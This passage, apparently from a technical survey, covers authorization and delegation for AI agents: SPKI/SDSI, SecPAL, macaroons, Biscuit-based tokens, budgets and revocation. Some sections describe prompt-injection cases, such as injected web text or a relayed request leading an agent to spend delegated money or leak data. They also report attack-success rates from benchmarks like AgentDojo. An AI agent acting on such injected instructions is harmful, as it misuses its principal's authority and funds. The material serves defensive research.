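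Their result assumes that the intersection of two authorizations can always be written down, but SPKI's notation, whose expressions are called tags, does not always allow this. Li and Mitchell report an example from Howell in which one tag covers every string that begins with "000" and another covers every string whose numerical value is 0.5. Infinitely many strings satisfy both, including "000.5", "000.50" and "000.500", and no finite set of tags describes exactly those strings. Howell suggested treating such intersections as empty, but then a verifier that combines tuples could refuse a request that both certificates allow. Clarke's algorithm avoids this problem because it compares each tag with the request rather than with other tags.

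Li and Mitchell think the underlying mistake is that tags describe strings of characters, while policies are about files, addresses and amounts. A tag can cover everything that starts with a certain prefix, which suits file paths because the folder comes first. But in an internet address such as "rooms.hotel.example", the most general part comes last, so a prefix can't confine a search agent to one company's sites. They prefer a language with a separate type for each kind of thing, such as file trees, internet addresses and ranges of numbers, and they show that policies in it remain practical to evaluate.

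Logicians also clarified what a local name means. An earlier logic by Martín Abadi allowed some conclusions about names that SDSI's own procedure did not. In that logic, "Lampson's k", where k is a key, refers to k even if nobody has defined "Lampson". Halpern and van der Meyden's *A Logic for SDSI's Linked Local Name Spaces* gives a logic that allows exactly the same conclusions as SDSI's procedure. It treats a name purely as a set of keys, separate from delegation, whereas Abadi had favoured reading names through "speaks for". On Halpern and van der Meyden's reading, P can add H to "P's contacts" without giving H any power, unless somebody has granted a permission to that name.

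### Thousands of short-lived agents

As with KeyNote, checking H's chain doesn't require predicting anything about H. The proof of permission therefore works unchanged for AI agents, as long as each agent has a key that others cannot use.

Large numbers of searchers are more of a problem. If P starts 1,000 searchers for a few minutes each, it needs 1,000 pairs of keys. It could sign a separate grant for each searcher, or sign one grant to "P's searcher" and 1,000 name certificates. The second way doesn't reduce the number of signatures, but it puts all the terms of access in one certificate, which P can change for later searchers without changing the other certificates. The service can also check the upper part of the chain once and reuse the result for all 1,000 searchers, if it keeps copies as SAFE does.

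Most subagents should not have to search for a chain. P already has the certificates that prove its own authority, so it can give them to each searcher at the start, along with the new ones. Discovery matters more for an outside agent such as H, which depends on B to pass on the earlier certificates. It also matters more for C, which gets authority from both P and Alice's expense workflow and has to find the right chain for each payment.

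Local names suit agents that have no lasting identity. A searcher that exists for three minutes has no reputation to look up and needs no entry in a global directory. The name "P's searcher" expresses the job P gave it, which is what matters to the service. The name lasts only as long as P's key. If P is temporary, Alice would do better to define "Alice's planner" and build the longer names on that, since her key is likely to outlast any of her agents.

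Replacing an agent is riskier, because a new certificate adds a key to a name without removing the old ones. Suppose B stops responding, and P starts a second booker and adds its key to "P's booker". If B was only slow, both agents can now spend Alice's money, and each may book a room. P can reduce this risk by issuing name certificates that expire after a few minutes and renewing each one while its agent is still working.

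## What do policy languages such as SecPAL add?

An SPKI/SDSI certificate has a fixed set of fields, and a delegator can only fill them in. P can give a searcher access to Alice's calendar from 14:00 to 14:10. But suppose Alice wants to let P start searchers at any time, as long as no grant lasts more than ten minutes. This condition compares two times that aren't known yet, and the certificate has no field for it. *Policy Description Language for Authorization Using Logic-Based Programming* (Hashimoto, Tsuji and colleagues, 2026; first published in Japanese in 2010) points out that SPKI's tags are predefined and cannot contain variables.

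From about 2000, researchers designed languages in which a credential is a statement in logic. Becker, Fournet and Gordon, in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, introduced one of these, SecPAL, in 2007. In SecPAL, Alice's condition takes one sentence, in which x, t1 and t2 are variables:

```
Alice says P can say0 x has calendar access from t1 till t2
      if t2 - t1 <= 10 minutes
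```

### From certificates to rules

Most of the new languages based their rules on Datalog, a small language for querying databases. In a Datalog rule, a conclusion holds if certain conditions hold, as in "x can enter if x is a guest". Given some facts, such as a guest list, a program can apply the rules until they produce no new facts.

Logic also gave credentials an exact meaning. Becker and colleagues criticise SPKI/SDSI and two later languages, XACML and XrML, for relying instead on long descriptions and algorithms that are ambiguous and sometimes inconsistent. The evaluation procedure for XrML, a digital rights language, might never finish.

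Delegation Logic, an early policy language, let a delegator state how many further steps of delegation it would accept. Binder attached an issuer to Datalog statements so a program could keep its own conclusions separate from claims made by others. The RT family grants permissions through roles, and researchers later analysed what its policies could ever permit. Cassandra added constraints, such as limits on times, and Becker used it to write a very large policy for electronic health records.

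DKAL, which came after SecPAL, focuses on the information that principals send each other. In *DKAL⋆*, Jeannin, de Caso and colleagues give the example of a retailer that trusts a payment provider to report who has paid. Even a simple purchase takes several messages between the customer, the retailer and the provider. Programmers usually write that exchange in ordinary code, where a mistake can undermine a correct policy. DKAL⋆ describes the policy and the messages together.

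### SecPAL's three rules

Every SecPAL assertion has the same form:

```
A says fact if fact1, ..., factn, c
```

A is the issuer. A fact consists of a subject and a verb phrase, such as "H can spend 700", and the policy's author can define new verb phrases. The facts after "if" are conditions that must hold according to A. The last part, c, is a constraint, such as a comparison of two numbers or a test of whether a file lies inside a folder.

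An engine draws conclusions from assertions using only three rules:

- **cond:** Replace the variables in one of A's assertions with constants. If A says all the conditional facts, and the constraint is true, then A says the main fact.
- **can say:** If A says that B can say a fact, and B says it, then A says it.
- **can act as:** If A says that B can act as C, then whatever A says about C, A also says about B.

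"Can say" resembles "controls" in the older calculus, and "can act as" resembles "speaks for". However, SecPAL has no general hand-off rule. If B states that H can act as B, the payment service ignores the statement unless its own policy accepts it from B.

"Can say" also has a subscript, either 0 or ∞. With 0, B's statement must follow from B's own assertions. With ∞, B may rely on what others say, if B has authorized them to say it.

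### Alice's trip in SecPAL

The first two assertions below belong to the payment service's own policy, and the other three are signed credentials. "Spend" means spend from Alice's account.

```
1. Service says Alice can say0 x can spend n
2. Service says x can say0 y can spend n
         if x can spend m, n <= m
3. Alice says P can spend 1500 if currentTime() <= 18:00
4. P says B can spend 1200 if currentTime() <= 17:00
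5. B says H can spend 700 if currentTime() <= 20:00
```

Assertion 1 makes Alice the root for her account. Assertion 2 lets anyone with a spending limit give someone else an equal or lower limit. Assertion 2 follows the pattern of a rule from Becker and colleagues, in which anyone who can read a folder may let others read a file in it, unless the file is confidential.

When H asks to pay $650 at 16:30, the service poses the query "Service says H can spend n, 650 <= n". The engine can answer it as follows:

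```
6.  Alice says P can spend 1500                     from 3, cond
7.  Service says Alice can say0 P can spend 1500    from 1, cond
8.  Service says P can spend 1500                   from 6 and 7, can say
9.  Service says P can say0 B can spend 1200        from 2 and 8, cond
10. P says B can spend 1200                         from 4, cond
11. Service says B can spend 1200                   from 9 and 10, can say
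12. Service says B can say0 H can spend 700         from 2 and 11, cond
13. B says H can spend 700                          from 5, cond
14. Service says H can spend 700                    from 12 and 13, can say
```

Since 650 is less than 700, the service pays. At 17:30, line 10 no longer follows because P's time limit has passed, so the service refuses, as it would with KeyNote or SPKI.

Amounts work differently. If B had written $2,000 instead of $700, SPKI would have cut H's limit to B's own $1,200. Here, the condition in assertion 2 fails and H gets nothing. Refusal exposes B's mistake at the first request, but it also blocks a $650 payment that B could have authorized.

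The subscript 0 in assertion 2 does not stop the chain from growing, because the assertion applies afresh to each new holder. It means only that each holder must make its own grants. (SecPAL can also limit a chain's length or who may join it, but that takes other assertions.)

The service can keep these lines as a record of why it paid. Anyone who evaluates the same assertions with the same clock time will reach the same answer, even if H would behave differently tomorrow.

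Conditions can also apply to parties the policy writer doesn't know. In an example from Becker and colleagues, a shop gives students a discount on Fridays. It lets any university say who is a student, and the Board of Education say what counts as a university. The payment service could similarly add "y is accredited" to assertion 2 and let a trade body say which agents are accredited. It could then refuse an unaccredited hotel agent without keeping a list of hotels, although P and B would need accreditation too.

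### Why SecPAL always returns an answer

PolicyMaker's general checking problem is undecidable because its credentials can contain arbitrary programs. SecPAL avoids this by restricting the form of an assertion, which a verifier can check before using it. An assertion is safe if it meets three conditions:

- No conditional fact contains "can say".
- Every variable in the constraint also appears elsewhere in the assertion.
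- If the main fact does not contain "can say", every variable in it also appears in a conditional fact.

B could not, for example, write "H can spend n if n <= 700". The variable n appears in no conditional fact, so the engine would have no values to test. Assertion 5 therefore states a ceiling, and the query compares the payment with it. A blanket permission such as "x can read Foo" is unsafe for the same reason, but the author can fix it by adding "if x is a user".

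The conditions ensure that every variable has a value by the time the engine tests a constraint. The engine never has to solve for an unknown, so policy writers can use almost any constraint that a computer can test quickly. Earlier languages had to restrict constraints much more tightly.

To answer queries, the engine translates the assertions into Datalog with constraints. Leaving out the clauses for "can act as", assertion 2 becomes:

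```
Service says[k] x can say0 y can spend n
      <-  Service says[k] x can spend m,  n <= m

Service says[∞] y can spend n
      <-  z says[0] y can spend n,
          Service says[∞] z can say0 y can spend n
```

The label in square brackets shows whether the engine may use the "can say" rule to establish the statement, and k stands for either value. Datalog can only recombine the names and numbers in the credentials, so only finitely many conclusions are possible and the search can always end.

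A naive search might still loop forever, because finding who can spend requires finding who else can spend. SecPAL's engine avoids this by keeping a table of subqueries and their answers. When a subquery comes up again, the engine reuses the answers instead of starting another search.

Becker and colleagues prove that, for safe assertions and queries, the engine always stops and finds exactly the answers that follow from the three rules. For a fixed query and fixed rules, its running time is polynomial in the number of simple grants and the length of the names and values in them. This bound suits an orchestrator such as P, whose thousand grants to searchers would count as simple. It gives less assurance against a hostile agent, which could send complicated rules of its own.

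SecPAL assertions cannot contain "not". Suppose one rule let agent P pay if agent B may not, and another let B pay if P may not. The rules would be equally consistent with permitting only P or only B, so they would have no single meaning. SecPAL allows "not" only in queries, which the service keeps in a table that maps each operation to a query.

Becker and colleagues use such queries to require two bank managers for a payment. A manager can initiate the payment only if nobody has already done so, and a different manager must authorize it. The bank's software must record who initiated the payment, because the basic language has no way to add that fact. A service should probably use "not" only for facts that it records itself, since requesters can withhold credentials that would count against them.

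### Datalog in agents' tokens

Some recent designs put Datalog into the tokens that agents carry. According to *Vouchsafe* (2026), a token in the Biscuit format consists of signed blocks containing facts, rules and checks. An agent can restrict what a Biscuit token permits before passing it on, without contacting the issuer. OAuth token exchange, by contrast, requires a network request for every delegation, according to *CAPMAS* (2026).

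Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a protocol that uses Biscuit for chains of agents. In its simplest version, users don't need to know any Datalog. They choose the permitted tools, budget, chain length and expiry, and the software generates checks from four templates. B's limits on H would look roughly like this, with the budget in cents because Biscuit's Datalog has no fractions:

```
check if budget($b), $b <= 70000;
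check if time($t), $t <= 20:00;
```

An intermediate version allows more conditions but no recursion, and an advanced one allows full Datalog with a limit of 1,000 iterations. A verifier that cannot handle the advanced version must reject tokens that use it rather than skip the parts it cannot process.

AIP treats H's faulty credential more strictly than the other systems do. Under AIP, a delegation that expires later than its parent is invalid, so H could not pay even at 16:30.

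Checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond in Prakash's tests. In a trial with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which included forged tokens and requests for tools outside the grant. The tests did not cover an agent that misuses a tool it is allowed to use, which Prakash says a token cannot prevent. Each token sets a maximum budget but does not keep a running balance, so other software has to add up what the agents spend.

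Other designers avoid logic languages. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens with a fixed vocabulary of constraints on each tool's arguments. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026) criticizes Biscuit, which embeds a Datalog engine, because its format does not come from the internet's main standards body. A fixed vocabulary is probably enough for limits on tools, amounts and times, but it is less useful for conditions its designers did not foresee, such as accreditation by a trade body.

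### A graph of delegations

*Overlaying Governance* describes a framework that stores delegations in a central graph instead of in tokens. People, agents and resources are nodes, and an edge might record that Alice has delegated to P until 18:00. The framework runs on OpenFGA, an open-source program that decides whether to grant access by following such relations.

Suppose S tries to read Alice's calendar. The check succeeds only if a chain of valid delegations connects S to a person who may read the calendar, and S has an active session in a scope that contains the calendar, such as a project or department. If a web page causes S to try something else, the check still uses the same chain and scope, so the page cannot add to S's permissions.

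The framework adds these checks to an organisation's existing policy without changing what people may do. It comes with a proof that an agent gains access only if an authorized person, a valid chain and a suitable scope support that access. In tests on models of Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. Average times more than doubled in the largest tests because some checks were much slower than the rest.

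The theorem guarantees less than assertion 2 does. It requires a person with the permission at the start of the chain, but does not compare what each agent received with what it passed on. The policy's designer has to define which scopes count as narrower. The theorem also does not establish that the agent is doing the authorized person's task, which matters when one agent works for several people. The framework assumes a central authority that everyone trusts, so it would suit agents within one company better than an outside agent such as H.

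### From a wish to a policy

Datalog rules can also take into account what an agent has read. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a monitor that treats agents as unpredictable black boxes. It records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action and checks the action against Datalog rules before it takes effect. One rule blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and secret data:

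```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

In one experiment, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data leaked it in all five trials, while agents under FORGE never did. On AgentDojo, a larger test of prompt injection, a different FORGE policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

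FORGE guarantees only that agents obey the policy as written. Suppose Alice tells P that its booker may spend up to $1,200 on hotels, and a language model translates this into assertion 4, which omits "on hotels". B could then spend $900 on a flight upgrade, and the proof would still be correct.

Such omissions are common. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a language model translate 372 written policies into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the policies were correct. A longer procedure raised this to 50.3%. It identified who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions, checked these elements against the organisation's vocabulary, then generated and tested the code.

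The single prompt often produced policies that were too broad. It left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one, and 62.5% of its prohibitions did not work. In a typical error, a permission for "the assigned nurse" becomes a permission for every nurse. The code still compiles, so a syntax check cannot catch the mistake. The longer procedure included every ownership condition and got 87.5% of the prohibitions right.

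These figures can't be read directly as an error rate for agents. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted a policy as wrong if it failed a style check, even if it would have worked, and a policy could pass their tests without matching what its author intended. Every sentence in their data named a subject, an action and a resource. Models would probably do worse on requests like Alice's "Find somewhere quiet near the station and don't overspend", which is much vaguer.

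Careful translation can still be useful. Palumbo and colleagues translated the written rules of simulated airline and retail help desks into Datalog. Enforcing the Datalog rules raised the agents' average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When a model does the translation, they recommend checking that every written requirement has a matching rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. They consider reliably generating a new policy for each task an unsolved problem.

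What the model reads before it writes the policy also matters. If P has already opened a hotel's web page, text injected into that page could affect the permissions themselves. *ActGov* (2026) instructs its policy-writing model to derive permissions only from the trusted task.

SecPAL could help Alice check the result before any agent starts work. A query can contain variables, so her software could show her every x and n for which "Service says x can spend n" holds. She would see that B can spend $1,200 and might notice that nothing limits this to hotels.

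## Can a delegator limit how authority is passed on?

Alice may let B spend $1,200 but not want B to pass any of that authority to H, a company she has never heard of. She could forbid further delegation, cap the number of steps, or restrict who may join the chain. Or she could allow delegation freely and make sure nobody passes on more authority than they hold.

### A yes, a no or a number

SPKI's designers argued in the 1990s about whether to control delegation, and Ellison and colleagues describe three camps. The first wanted no control, because a holder barred from delegating a permission can still lend its private key to someone else or sign whatever requests another party sends. A ban therefore doesn't work, and it may encourage people to share keys.

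The second camp wanted a yes-or-no flag. Its example was the US Commerce Department, which might let software manufacturers declare their own encryption products exportable. The department would want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, so no manufacturer should be able to pass the permission on to another. The third camp wanted a numeric limit on how far a permission could spread.

The original design limited delegation depth with a number, but the group dropped it because nobody could predict the right depth. Someone can always need one more step, for instance to create a temporary key for a laptop. A number also does little to limit how widely authority spreads, since a holder one step down can still delegate to a thousand others. The group chose the flag, assuming that people either value their keys too much to lend them or keep them in hardware that prevents copying. It conceded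 that such hardware would not stop a holder from signing other people's requests, although the lack of a network connection might.

With AI agents, relaying is a bigger problem than lending a key. B's host can keep the key where the model cannot reach it, but B is always connected, and its job is to act on text that others send. If H writes "please pay this hotel $650" and B complies, H has used B's authority without holding any credential. A prompt injection has the same effect, even if B doesn't intend to help. The flag still forces the request to go through B, where B's own limits apply and the payment service can record B's key.

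### Limits that hold in SecPAL

A depth limit can also fail within the logic itself. Becker and colleagues show that in two other policy languages, XrML and Delegation Logic, a delegate can escape the limit by inventing a new term. Suppose Alice lets P say which hotels are approved, but forbids P to delegate that decision. P writes:

```
P says x is approved if x is approved2
P says B can say0 x is approved2
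```

Alice's limit covers "approved" but not "approved2", so P can still delegate the decision to B. When B says that a hotel is "approved2", P's first rule turns this into a statement by P that the hotel is "approved", which Alice accepts.

The trick fails in SecPAL. If Alice writes "P can say0 x is approved", P's statement must follow from P's own assertions, which do not include B's opinion. Becker and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole derivation. They think a language with this guarantee would be much harder to design if the delegation limit could be any whole number.

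Alice can still allow a fixed number of steps, by nesting one "can say" inside another:

```
Alice says P can say0 x is approved
Alice says P can say0 y can say0 x is approved
```

The second assertion lets P appoint B to approve hotels, but B cannot appoint anyone else. Alternatively, Alice can allow a chain of any length and restrict who joins it:

```
Alice says x can say0 y is approved if x is an approver
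Alice says P is an approver
Alice says x can say0 z is an approver
      if x is an approver, z has address e,
         e matches *@tripfirm.example
```

P can now appoint B, and B can appoint others, as long as every delegate has an address at the same firm. Becker and colleagues call this width-bounded delegation, and write that SPKI/SDSI, XrML and Delegation Logic cannot enforce it. Width-bounded delegation restricts who can be a delegate but not how many, so P could still appoint a thousand of the firm's agents.

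P can also relay B's choices by asking B for a list of hotels and signing each name itself. The proof then depends only on P's assertions, as Alice required, even though B chose the hotels.

### The case against blocking delegation

Alan Karp, who has worked on delegation for decades, thinks such limits often make systems less secure. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (2026), he objected that they depend on the delegator knowing how the delegate's business works. A maximum delegation depth of three may work until a supplier adds a step that countersigns requests. A restriction on who may receive authority can fail when the supplier reorganises.

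His other objection concerns a holder who has permission to query and update a database and is already at the maximum delegation depth. The holder wants to run a query using a program it only half trusts. The safe course is to give the program a credential for queries alone, but the depth limit forbids another delegation. The holder may be tempted to hand over its own credential instead, which would let the program update the database too. Since both would be using the same credential, nobody could tell afterwards which of them made a change.

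Karp would replace the block with a request, such as "Please do not delegate". People who need to break the rule could give a reason, and the owner could review the exceptions and improve the policy. He bases this on his years as a consultant and on the view that most people want to follow a policy unless it stops them doing their job. His argument is less convincing for AI agents. A written request influences a model but doesn't guarantee that it will comply, and B may have paid H long before anyone reads B's reasons.

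Tomašev and colleagues observe that an agent may be able to do a task without being able to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy, which is a reason for limits that Karp's examples do not cover. They suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what a delegator may grant, and an outside verifier to approve a proposed transfer. If B were good at comparing rooms but bad at choosing hotel agents, Alice would have reason to stop B from hiring H, but not from starting a helper with fewer powers than B's own.

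A depth limit treats these two cases alike, while SecPAL's membership rule can distinguish them. It is probably better to let agents delegate freely within one company and restrict delegation to outsiders, even though a reorganisation will sometimes break the rule.

### Adding caveats to a token

Alice can require that no step in the delegation increases the authority she passes on, whoever receives it. An early method was the restricted proxy, which lets one party act with another's rights under stated conditions. *Proxy-Based Authorization and Accounting for Distributed Systems* (Neuman, 1993) used restricted proxies both to decide what a party may do and to account for what it uses.

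Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, made restrictions of this kind very cheap to add. A macaroon is a token that lets whoever holds it make requests, subject to a list of caveats, all of which must be true when the holder uses it. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code, and the code does not reveal the key. In a macaroon, each code serves as the key for the next one:

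```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)                                  service to Alice
s1 = HMAC(s0, "dollars <= 1500, time <= 18:00")    Alice to P
s2 = HMAC(s1, "dollars <= 1200, time <= 17:00")    P to B
s3 = HMAC(s2, "dollars <= 700,  time <= 20:00")    B to H
```

K is a root key that only the payment service has, and id is a public label the service uses to look up the right root key. P can add B's limits without contacting anyone. The token it gives B contains the label, the caveats so far and the latest code, s2, but not s0 or s1.

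When H asks for $650, the service recomputes the codes from K, compares the last one with s3 and tests every caveat. At 17:30 the request fails because the time limit P set for B has passed, even though B's own caveat allows requests until 20:00. H can add caveats but cannot remove B's $700 limit, because it would have to present s2, which it cannot compute from s3.

A plain macaroon leaves delegation uncontrolled, since any holder can copy it and pass it on. But a caveat can restrict where the token works, for example to one network address. It can also demand proof from another service. Suppose P wants a trade body to confirm that whoever uses B's token is accredited:

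1. P chooses a new key, r, and encrypts it twice. One copy, together with the condition, is for the trade body. The other, which P locks with the token's current code, is for the payment service.
2. P adds both copies to the token as a caveat.
3. The agent using the token sends the first copy to the trade body, which checks the condition and returns a second macaroon with r as its root key.
4. The payment service unlocks its own copy of r and uses it to check the second macaroon.

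The payment service needs no relationship with the trade body, and the second macaroon can expire within seconds.

In Birgisson and colleagues' tests, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, signing with the older RSA scheme took 458, and generating a pair of RSA keys took 54,000. Generating key pairs for P's thousand searchers would have taken 54 seconds, while their Python prototype could have added a thousand caveats in about 0.05 seconds. Speed matters less now that signing is faster. Prakash reports that AIP, his protocol for agents, creates a simple signed token in 18 microseconds on recent hardware with a newer signature scheme.

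Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires K, and anyone who has K can rewrite the caveats. H therefore cannot check its token before holding a room for Alice. The codes also don't prove who added a caveat, because P could have produced everything in H's token by itself. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons have no real advantage over systems such as SPKI/SDSI except efficiency and ease of adoption.

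### Tokens made for agents

Biscuit tokens let holders add restrictions, as macaroons do, but use public-key signatures instead of HMACs. Any service with the right public key can check a Biscuit without being able to forge one.

AIP, which builds on Biscuit, allows three delegations by default. Each delegator signs a new block, which must give a reason for the delegation. An agent that finishes its task can add a block reporting the result and the cost. P's grant to B and B's grant to H would use two of the three delegations. H could delegate once more, but the recipient could not pass on any of its authority, which is Karp's database problem.

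In Prakash's tests, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a token with five delegations stayed under 2.5 kilobytes. The 600 attacks that AIP rejected were 100 attempts of each of six kinds. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, but it missed delegations beyond the maximum depth and delegations with no reason given, because it has no rules about either. These two results therefore confirm that AIP enforces its extra rules, not that it is better at stopping the same attacks. The rule about reasons is also easy to satisfy, since the verifier checks only that the field is not empty.

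Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issue authority for individual tool calls. The model proposes a call, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to allow it. If so, the engine signs a token for one action on one resource, valid for a short time and a fixed number of calls. A gateway checks the token before the tool runs. An agent may delegate its token to another agent in the same session if the new token obeys this rule:

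```
action' = action        resource' = resource
calls' <= calls         expiry' <= expiry        depth' < depth
```

The policy also lists which types of agent may delegate to which, such as a supervisor to a worker. The gateway checks which agent is presenting a token, so stealing a token is not enough to use it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, with one run for each model:

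| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% |

These figures measure the whole system, which also checks whether sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient, come from a trusted source, so they provide little evidence about delegation. In separate scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in another session. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds.

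Errors in the policy can get an agent suspended, because every refusal lowers the agent's trust score and, by default, three in a row lead the system to suspend it. AgentCap therefore includes a program that checks the policy for contradictions in advance. In a customer-service policy, the program found that no agent could get permission to delete a customer, because two rules conflicted. AgentCap leaves delegation between agents run by different organisations to future work, so it does not yet cover H.

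Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose "Delegation Capability Tokens", which they would build on macaroons or Biscuit. In their example, a token gives read-only access to one project folder on a Google Drive server, and each later delegate can add restrictions. They offer the idea as an illustration and have not built or tested it. *CAPMAS* also starts from macaroons, and adds a model trained to work out what to authorize from a plain-language request.

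### Two bookers and one budget

Suppose P starts a second booker, B2, and gives it $1,200 as well. Both chains are valid because $1,200 is less than Alice's $1,500, but the two bookers can together spend $2,400. If P also spent its own $1,500, the total could reach $3,900.

Attenuation compares each delegate with its delegator, while a budget limits what all the delegates spend between them. If b is P's limit, and b1 and b2 are the limits of the two bookers, the conditions are:

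```
attenuation:   b1 <= b   and   b2 <= b
budget:        spent by B + spent by B2 + spent by P  <=  b
```

B's chain does not mention B2, so checking B's credentials cannot reveal the problem. AIP's tokens keep no running balance, and AIP leaves the problem to other software. AgentCap's gateway tracks how many calls a token has left, but its delegation rule compares each new token only with its parent. The rule alone would therefore let an agent with five calls give five to each of two others. Counting calls also would not limit the dollars spent.

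*Constraining Credential Usage in Logic-Based Access Control* (2010) explains that an issuer may not know everything her credential makes possible, because a proof may combine it with credentials from other parties. Overspending is one example of a wider problem, in which individually permitted actions add up to a forbidden result.

P could divide the money, giving B $800 and B2 $700. This needs no new software, but neither booker can pay for a $900 room, even if the other has spent nothing. It also relies on P to divide the money correctly, because the payment service checks one chain at a time and cannot detect whether P has allocated the same dollars twice.

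### Counters and single-use credentials

A shared counter removes the need to trust P. The payment service gives each grant an identifier and records how much anyone has spent under it. Before making a payment of x dollars, it checks every grant in the chain:

```
spent(g) + x <= limit(g)     for every grant g in the chain
```

If the payment passes, the service adds x to the total for each of those grants. Once B has spent $1,200, a request from B2 for another $1,200 fails, because it would take the total under Alice's grant to $2,400. A request for $300 would succeed. The service has to check and update the totals in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could check two requests that arrived together against totals of zero.

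This adds little work for a payment service that already handles every payment from Alice's account. It is harder if she wants one budget to cover purchases from an airline and a hotel group that each check tokens themselves. Both would have to consult the same counter before every sale, so they would lose one of the main benefits of signed tokens, which is that a service can check them without contacting anyone. If the counter went down, they would have to turn away valid requests or risk letting Alice's agents exceed the budget. Whoever ran the counter would also see everything her agents bought.

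Macaroons could carry such a rule without a change to their format. Alice could add a caveat requiring proof of approval from a budget service, which would approve one payment at a time and deduct it from her total. Each approval would have to name the specific payment, or an agent could use the same approval twice.

The other repair is a credential that works only once. In *Delegation and Agreement Based Certification Policy*, Szabo agreed with the SPKI camp that considered a ban on delegation hard to enforce, but pointed out that a limit on use is much easier to enforce. The server can keep a list of the unused certificates it has issued and cross each one off when it is used, without having to know who used it.

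Alice could therefore give P fifteen single-use credentials worth $100 each. P might carelessly give twelve to B and twelve to B2, so that nine went to both. Whichever booker used a shared credential first would get the money, and the total spent could not exceed $1,500.

KeyNote and SecPAL have no built-in way to limit how many times a credential is used, because a credential in these systems can support any number of proofs. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues) presents a system that can. It uses linear logic, in which a proof uses up the statements it relies on. With one credential that reads "B may pay $100", B can prove that it may make one such payment, but not two. The paper's examples are concert tickets and permission to open a door once. An earlier version, *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access Control* (Bauer, Bowers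 and colleagues, 2006), also mentions spending money. *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge* (Garg, Bauer and colleagues) develops a linear logic that also covers what principals assert and know.

Even with the logic, a central computer still has to record which digital credentials agents have used, because agents can copy them as often as they like.

Bowers and colleagues also try to prevent misbehaviour or a failure from using up a credential for nothing. Suppose H presents seven $100 credentials to pay for a $650 room, the service crosses them off, and the hotel's system then crashes. Alice has lost almost half her budget and has no room. The service could reserve the credentials until the hotel confirms, and release them if it doesn't, but the service would then have to keep more records and decide how long to wait.

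A counter is usually more convenient for money because it can deduct exactly $650, with no need for change. Single-use credentials work better for actions that cannot be divided, such as cancelling one booking or signing one rental agreement.

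## How can delegated authority be withdrawn?

Suppose Alice cancels the trip at 16:30. P may spend until 18:00 and B until 17:00, so they could still book something if she waits for their credentials to expire. To revoke P's authority, somebody has to decide which other agents lose theirs too, and the payment service has to learn of the decision before it accepts another request. Some of the agents' work may also be waiting in a queue or running on another company's computer, where it can go ahead without another check of P's credentials.

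### Recursive revocation

In the 1970s, database researchers worked out rules for who should lose authority. In System R, an early relational database from IBM, the creator of a table could let other users read or change it and pass these privileges on. Griffiths and Wade gave it a rule of recursive revocation in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (1976). When a user loses a privilege, the database also deletes the grants that this user made, unless the user could still have made them under a grant from someone else. It then does the same for everyone who loses the privilege as a result. *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a 2005 set of Purdue University lecture slides, describes the mechanism as essentially unchanged in later databases.

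Revoking a grant is meant to leave the database as if nobody had ever made that grant, so the database has to record when each grant was made. Without those times, P and B could protect each other from revocation by granting each other the privilege. After Alice revoked P's privilege, each would still appear to hold it from the other.

Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, found a flaw in the record-keeping. System R stored at most one grant of each kind from one user to another. Suppose it received these:

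| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Alice to P |
| 9:10 | P to B |
| 9:20 | E to P |
| 9:30 | P to B, again |

If Alice revokes her grant, P's 9:10 grant to B must also be revoked, because P had no other source of authority at the time. The 9:30 grant should remain, because by then P also had authority from E. A database that stored only the 9:10 grant would wrongly revoke B's authority. Fagin's version stores every grant with its time and comes with a proof that it revokes correctly.

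Other policies are possible. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, add a revoke command that leaves the user's own grants in place, as though the person revoking had made them. With it, Alice could replace a faulty planner while its searchers carried on. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, sort policies by three choices, which combine into eight kinds of revocation:

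- **Propagation:** Either only the delegate loses authority, or those it delegated to lose theirs as well.
- **Dominance:** Either the delegate keeps what it holds from others, or the revoker can also remove grants by people whose own authority came from the revoker.
- **Resilience:** Either the revoker deletes a grant, which someone could make again, or adds a lasting prohibition that overrides later grants.

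Under System R's rule, revoking a grant also revokes the grants that depend on it, but it leaves independent grants in place and allows new ones. If Alice learned that C was faulty, she might want a stronger revocation. Deleting P's grant to C would not be enough, because C also holds one from E. If both P and E got their authority from Alice, she could remove both grants and add a prohibition to stop E from authorizing C again.

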